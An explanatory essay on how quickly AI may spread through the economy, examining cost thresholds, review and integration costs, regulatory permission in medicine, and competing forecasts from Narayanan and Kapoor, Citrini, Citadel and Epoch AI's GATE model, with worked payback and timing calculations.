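A firm that uses AI may have an employee who drafts emails with it, or may have rebuilt its customer service around it. Drafting emails requires little more than a subscription, but rebuilding customer service can require new software, new procedures and a way to handle mistakes, so its cost threshold depends much more on integration and review costs.

Most firms that use AI are closer to the first. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 66% use it to help people with their tasks, while only 2% report that it has reduced employment. Firms with falling employment tended to have put AI into business functions and invested in changing their operations. Once the researchers accounted for this, workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not linked to falling employment. The study cannot prove that AI caused the reductions, since firms already cutting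 costs may also be more likely to automate.

In 77% of the business exchanges in Anthropic's data, the customer's software handed Claude a task to complete rather than working on it with Claude step by step. This seems to show much more replacement, but each exchange is only one request and one answer, so a company could automate thousands of small requests while people still run the process around them.

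### Layoffs attributed to AI

Job losses might show whether AI is replacing whole processes. One way to look for them is to count the layoffs that companies attribute to AI, but that count means little unless compared with all layoffs. US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month, so if companies attributed 5,000 layoffs a month to AI, that would be less than half a percent of the total.

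A count of layoffs attributed to AI can also be too high or too low. A company with weak sales may prefer to blame AI for its layoffs because that sounds more modern. Another may use AI to avoid replacing people who leave, which reduces employment without any layoffs. The count also excludes jobs that AI creates.

The International Center for Law & Economics' review *AI Productivity and Labor* (February 2026) concluded that firms had so far adjusted by moving people between tasks and raising productivity, rather than by mass displacement. This is evidence against widespread replacement of workers up to early 2026, but it provides almost no evidence about price. A company may have kept its staff because AI was too expensive, too unreliable or too difficult to install, or because it used AI to produce more with the same people.

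### Medicine and the need for permission

In medicine, AI may go unused even when it is capable and cheap enough for a task, because the law requires a doctor. Watkins describes a scenario in which liability, insurers' rules, medical device approval and state AI laws limit its use in healthcare, however good the models become. A patient cannot sue a model for malpractice, so hospitals still need a person accountable for the decision.

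Utah has allowed a company's AI to do one fairly simple task, renewing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

The more checking a state requires, the more each prescription costs. Suppose the AI costs 50 cents per prescription and a physician who earns $150 an hour takes five minutes to check each one. The total is $13, of which $12.50 is for review, so making the AI free would save only 50 cents. If the physician instead checks one prescription in 20, the average cost falls to about $1.13.

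Permission can therefore move a task across its price threshold even if the AI gets no cheaper. In a state that has not given permission, a company may be unable to offer the service at any price. If many states copied Utah at once, AI prescribing could spread quickly, and someone looking only at prices and adoption rates might wrongly credit the latest price cut.

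## Forecasting abrupt AI deployment

Forecasters using much the same evidence expect AI to take anywhere from a few years to several decades to spread through the economy. They disagree mainly about what will limit its use.

### The case for an abrupt rise

Dafoe pointed out in 2018 that a capability that is costly to develop but cheap to run could spread very quickly once it exists. The computers that trained the system could then run thousands of copies of it, whereas manufacturers had to build each tomato harvester separately. If a developer trains a model on 50,000 chips, and each chip can then do one person's work, the developer has the equivalent of 50,000 new workers when training ends.

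If AI is cheap to run from the start, its use doesn't have to wait for a lower price, and any jump in use would directly follow the invention. Dafoe's point still matters for AI that works but costs too much to run, because once the running cost falls, supply can grow quickly without anyone repeating the training.

Dafoe also discussed inputs that are useful only in combination, and gave an example in which progress equals the smallest of three inputs. Dafoe was writing about AI capabilities, but the same formula can describe use:

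use = the smallest of (capability, affordability, organisational readiness)

Let each input run from 0 to 1. If affordability is 0.1 and the other two are 0.9, use is 0.1, and making AI fully affordable raises it to 0.9. If organisational readiness is 0.2 instead, the same price cut raises use only to 0.2. A price cut raises use sharply only when the other inputs are already high.

AI also reaches customers as software, so a supplier can offer a new model to all of them on the same day. Households, by contrast, often waited for an old bulb to fail before buying an LED.

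Finally, one general model can do many kinds of work, so a single price cut affects them all. Tasks become worthwhile together only if the cost of AI starts at a similar multiple of each task's threshold. Suppose AI costs twice the threshold for translating a manual, four times the threshold for checking invoices and 100 times the threshold for auditing accounts. A fivefold price cut makes the first two worthwhile. If the price keeps falling fivefold a year, auditing becomes worthwhile almost two years later.

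### The case for a gradual rise

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, people's decisions to use them, and any wider changes needed in organisations and laws. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit.

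Electricity is their main example of slow organisational change. Its productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant changing how they managed, hired and trained workers.

Safety can slow product development. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first. Self-driving cars improved by learning from driving on real roads, but safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing, and the process took more than two decades.

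Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against treating availability as use. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The distinction still matters, although these figures are more than two years old and are weak evidence about newer AI agents.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay from September 2025, gives an example from ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use then rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The low initial use supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since most people did not start using the models as soon as they were released. The later rise suggests that a supplier can change what a very large number of people use by altering a default setting. Changing a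 default is much easier than reorganising a hospital, however, so the example is most relevant to tasks that people already do with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast assumes that the main limits lie outside AI systems, so better or cheaper AI does little to remove them. This assumption is reasonable for medical regulation and for experiments that have to take place in the real world. It is less certain for integration costs, because AI can write some of the software that connects it to a company's systems. They accept that their whole thesis may be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

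*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that impacts may be gradual only at first. Slow early use can be followed by a rapid rise. On a logistic curve that just meets the three-year convention for abrupt deployment, use in successive years might be 0.5%, 2%, 9%, 29%, 64% and 88%, so it would be easy to dismiss in the first two years.

The growth rate of adoption is more informative than its level. On that curve, the ratio of users to non-users more than quadruples every year. For US firms using AI to produce goods or services, the ratio rose only about 2.8-fold in the nearly two years to August 2025. If growth continues at that rate and every firm eventually uses AI, going from 10% to 90% of firms would take about eight years. This doesn't yet look like an abrupt rise, though the rate could increase, and the data count even the lightest use.

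### The Citrini scenario and its critics

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay by the investment research firm Citrini Research, describes a much faster rise. It is written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI has replaced so many white-collar workers that US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak. Citrini called it a scenario rather than a prediction, but it held Wall Street's attention for a week, according to Fortune (2026).

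In the scenario, companies lay off staff and spend part of the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. One company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million, so its total cost falls from $105 million to $90 million. The companies that AI threatens most adopt it fastest, because they can't risk falling behind. Competition would then give many users at once a reason to act, much as the loss of the braceros did for tomato growers.

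The scenario is fast because it assumes that companies can use better AI to cut payroll within months, with little delay for integration or review. For an economic crisis to follow, it must also be true that no other spending makes up for the lost wages. Deployment could be abrupt without causing a crisis, so arguments about consumer demand do not settle how quickly companies will use AI.

Citadel Securities' *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) replied that the share of working-age adults using AI for work every day had been stable, which is hard to reconcile with imminent mass replacement. It also argued that rapid automation would raise the price of computing until people became cheaper again for some tasks. In Citrini's example, an extra $15 million of AI replaces $30 million of payroll. If the price of computing doubled, the extra AI would also cost $30 million, and the company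 would save nothing by switching.

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, replying to Citadel in GeekWire, argued that this limit is only a "speed bump" because the price per token had been falling about tenfold a year. He acknowledged that the cost per task was falling more slowly. He expected institutional obstacles to delay large-scale displacement but not prevent it.

Both arguments can be correct at different times. A sudden rush of demand can make computing scarce for months or years, while better algorithms and new chips reduce the cost of each task over a longer period. In *Elastic Expectations*, a later note from Citadel, Flight (2026) reported that average token prices fell 40% between the end of June and mid-August 2026. Over roughly the same period, the rental price of the H100, a widely used AI chip, rose about 20% from its June low. Part of the fall in token prices came from customers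 switching to cheaper models, and seven weeks is too short to rule out a shortage later.

Harder tasks may also need much more computing. Flight (2026) argued in *The Economics of Intelligence* that computing needs rise with the square of a task's complexity, which could limit general displacement. A task twice as complex would then need four times as much computing. If computing costs fall fivefold a year, each doubling of complexity delays crossing the cost threshold by about ten months, which spreads deployment out but doesn't stop it.

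### The GATE model

Epoch AI built GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) to simulate how investment in computing leads to automation and economic growth. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), measures AI development by effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Above a starting level, each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI do the same additional share of tasks:

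share AI can do = *f* + (1 − *f*) × (number of tenfold increases ÷ *G*)

Here *f* is the share that AI can already do. *G*, which the paper calls the "FLOP gap", is the number of tenfold increases between the point where automation begins to grow and the point where AI can do every task. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, a measure of computation.

If *f* is 10% and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the share that AI can do rises from 10% to 90% in 1.8 years when *G* is 2, 3.6 years when it is 4, and 7.1 years when it is 8. The model's users choose the gap from a wide range because nobody knows its true value. The gap, like the spread of break-even prices, largely determines whether the rise is abrupt.

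In Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025), even cautious settings give the world enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth in the model during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. According to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the default settings give world economic growth of 23% in 2027.

These results depend on the assumptions that AI can eventually do every task if it has enough computing, and that it can replace people without robots or other equipment. They also depend on having an imaginary planner decide, in everyone's interest, how much to invest and which tasks to automate. The planner faces costs for expanding computing quickly, but the model includes no competing companies and no regulations that protect particular occupations.

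The planner in the GATE model invests far more than real companies do. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Epoch AI advises against treating GATE's results as precise predictions. The model is more useful for exploring how quickly AI could become able to do the world's work than for predicting when it will actually be used.

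### A forecast for one task

A forecast for a single task is easier to check than one for the whole economy. Suppose a task costs $40 by hand. Today AI can do it with $100 of computing and $10 of human review, and the cost of computing falls fivefold a year. After *t* years, AI costs

$100 × 5^(−*t*) + $10

This equals $40 when computing has fallen to $30, which takes about nine months:

*t* = ln(100 ÷ 30) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.75 years

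If review costs $35, the cost of computing has to fall to $5, which takes about 1.9 years. If review costs $40, AI never becomes cheaper than doing the task by hand. The table shows how the crossing date depends on the cost of review and how fast computing gets cheaper.

| Review cost | Computing cost halves each year | Falls fivefold each year | Falls tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.7 years | 0.75 years | 0.5 years |
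| $25 | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| $35 | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years |
| $40 | never | never | never |

At the crossing, the business saves nothing, so it has no money to put towards integration. Suppose fitting AI into its systems costs $600,000 and it does the task 10,000 times a year. With $10 of review, the saving reaches $20 a task after about 1.4 years, when computing has fallen to $10. At that saving, the business recovers the integration cost in three years:

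$600,000 ÷ ($20 × 10,000) = 3 years

If computing were free, the saving would rise to $30 a task and the payback time would fall to two years. But if review costs $35 a task, the saving can never exceed $5, and recovering the $600,000 would take at least 12 years. Few businesses would accept that, even though AI is already cheaper per task.

The payback time depends just as much on the number of tasks. If each task saves $20, a business with 100,000 tasks a year recovers the same integration cost in less than four months, while one with 1,000 tasks a year needs 30 years. The smaller business would probably have to wait for a supplier to sell a finished product that needs little integration.

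### When better reliability looks like a lower price

A more reliable model can cut the cost of review while computing also gets cheaper. Suppose another business also pays $40 to do a task by hand. Using AI would cost $49, with $10 for computing and $39 for review. A year later, a new model brings the total down to $17, with $2 for computing and $15 for review, which costs less because the model makes fewer mistakes.

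| | Computing costs $10 | Computing costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Review costs $39 | $49 | $41 |
| Review costs $15 | $25 | $17 |

The business starts using AI in the same year that computing prices fall by 80%, but that fall alone would not have made AI cheaper than doing the task by hand. It would have left the total cost at $41, while the improvement in reliability alone would have lowered it to $25. A chart of computing prices could therefore wrongly suggest that the price fall was enough to trigger deployment.

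A price cut on an existing model can help show whether price or reliability was limiting adoption, since the model's reliability stays the same. If businesses that weren't using the model still don't adopt it, price was probably not what stopped them. If a more reliable model costs more per token and new users adopt it anyway, reliability is the better explanation.

Better reliability could also make deployment more abrupt than a falling price would. A new model reaches every customer on the same day, and it can make a task worth automating even when no cut in the price of computing could. But businesses save only when they check the model's work less, and they first have to learn that doing so is safe. After the failure of Epic's sepsis tool, a hospital would have good reason to keep checking a new one for years, however well it did in the supplier's tests.

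### A forecasting procedure

The same approach works for other tasks. The steps below continue the original example, in which the task costs $40 to do by hand and $100 in computing to do with AI today.

1. Find the binding barrier by removing one obstacle at a time. With $10 of review, free computing cuts the cost of using AI from $110 to $10, so computing is the barrier. With $40 of review, free computing makes no difference to the decision. Some barriers have no price, such as a missing licence or knowledge that nobody has written down. Slides that Narayanan presented to the World Bank suggest different evidence for each stage: benchmarks for AI methods, trials with professionals for products, surveys for early use, and economic statistics for wider changes.

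2. Estimate the spread of thresholds. Suppose the most that a business can spend on computing, after paying for review, lies between $5 and $60 for the middle 80% of businesses. If computing costs fall fivefold a year, they reach $60 after about four months and $5 after 1.9 years. If every business switched as soon as AI became worthwhile, the 10–90 time would be about 1.5 years, well within the convention for abrupt deployment.

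3. Give the crossing date as a range. In the table above, it runs from six months to more than four years. Solar forecasters repeatedly expected costs to fall too slowly, so the range should include rates faster than the forecaster thinks likely. The chance that the crossing never happens needs its own estimate. If there is a 20% chance that review will always cost more than the work it saves, the chance of a crossing by any given date cannot be higher than 80%.

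4. Add the delays for approval, integration and learning. Delays that differ between businesses make the rise slower as well as later. Suppose the middle 80% of businesses take between six months and four years to adopt AI after it becomes worthwhile, a range of 3.5 years. If the crossing dates and the delays both follow bell curves and are unrelated, the two ranges combine as follows:

   10–90 time ≈ √(1.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 3.8 years

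   Use would pass 10% after about 1.4 years and 90% after about 5.3.

5. Decide in advance which observations would change the forecast, and by how much.

In this example, a faster fall in price would barely change how abruptly deployment rises. If computing costs fell tenfold a year instead of fivefold, the 10–90 time would shorten only from 3.8 to 3.7 years. If ready-made products narrowed the range of delays from 3.5 years to two, the 10–90 time would drop to 2.5 years, and deployment would be abrupt. Although the delays are invented and cannot show how long real businesses will take, the example shows why a forecaster should spend at least as much effort measuring delays as predicting prices.

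The table lists some observations that should lead to a new forecast.

| Observation | Likely reason | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| People spend much less time checking each task, with no rise in serious errors | AI has become more reliable | Earlier crossing, and a smaller chance that it never happens |
| The ratio of users to non-users quadruples for two years running | Many businesses have similar thresholds and short delays | Shorter 10–90 time |
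| The cost of a completed task stops falling while demand for computing grows | Computing is scarce | Later crossing |
| Suppliers sell products that work without a long integration project | Integration has become cheaper and quicker | Shorter delays, especially for small businesses |
| Prices fall, but mainly existing users buy more | Other businesses face a different barrier | Longer delays for new users |

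Some evidence already supports the last of these. Flight's August note, based on spending records from more than 70,000 firms, found that as token prices fell in July 2026, monthly AI spending per employee rose by 49% among the top 1% of spenders and by 9% at the median firm. Since October 2023, it had risen by $6,542 in the top group and by $9.63 at the median. Cheaper AI has so far been followed by much heavier use at firms that already knew what to do with it, while the typical firm still spends very little.
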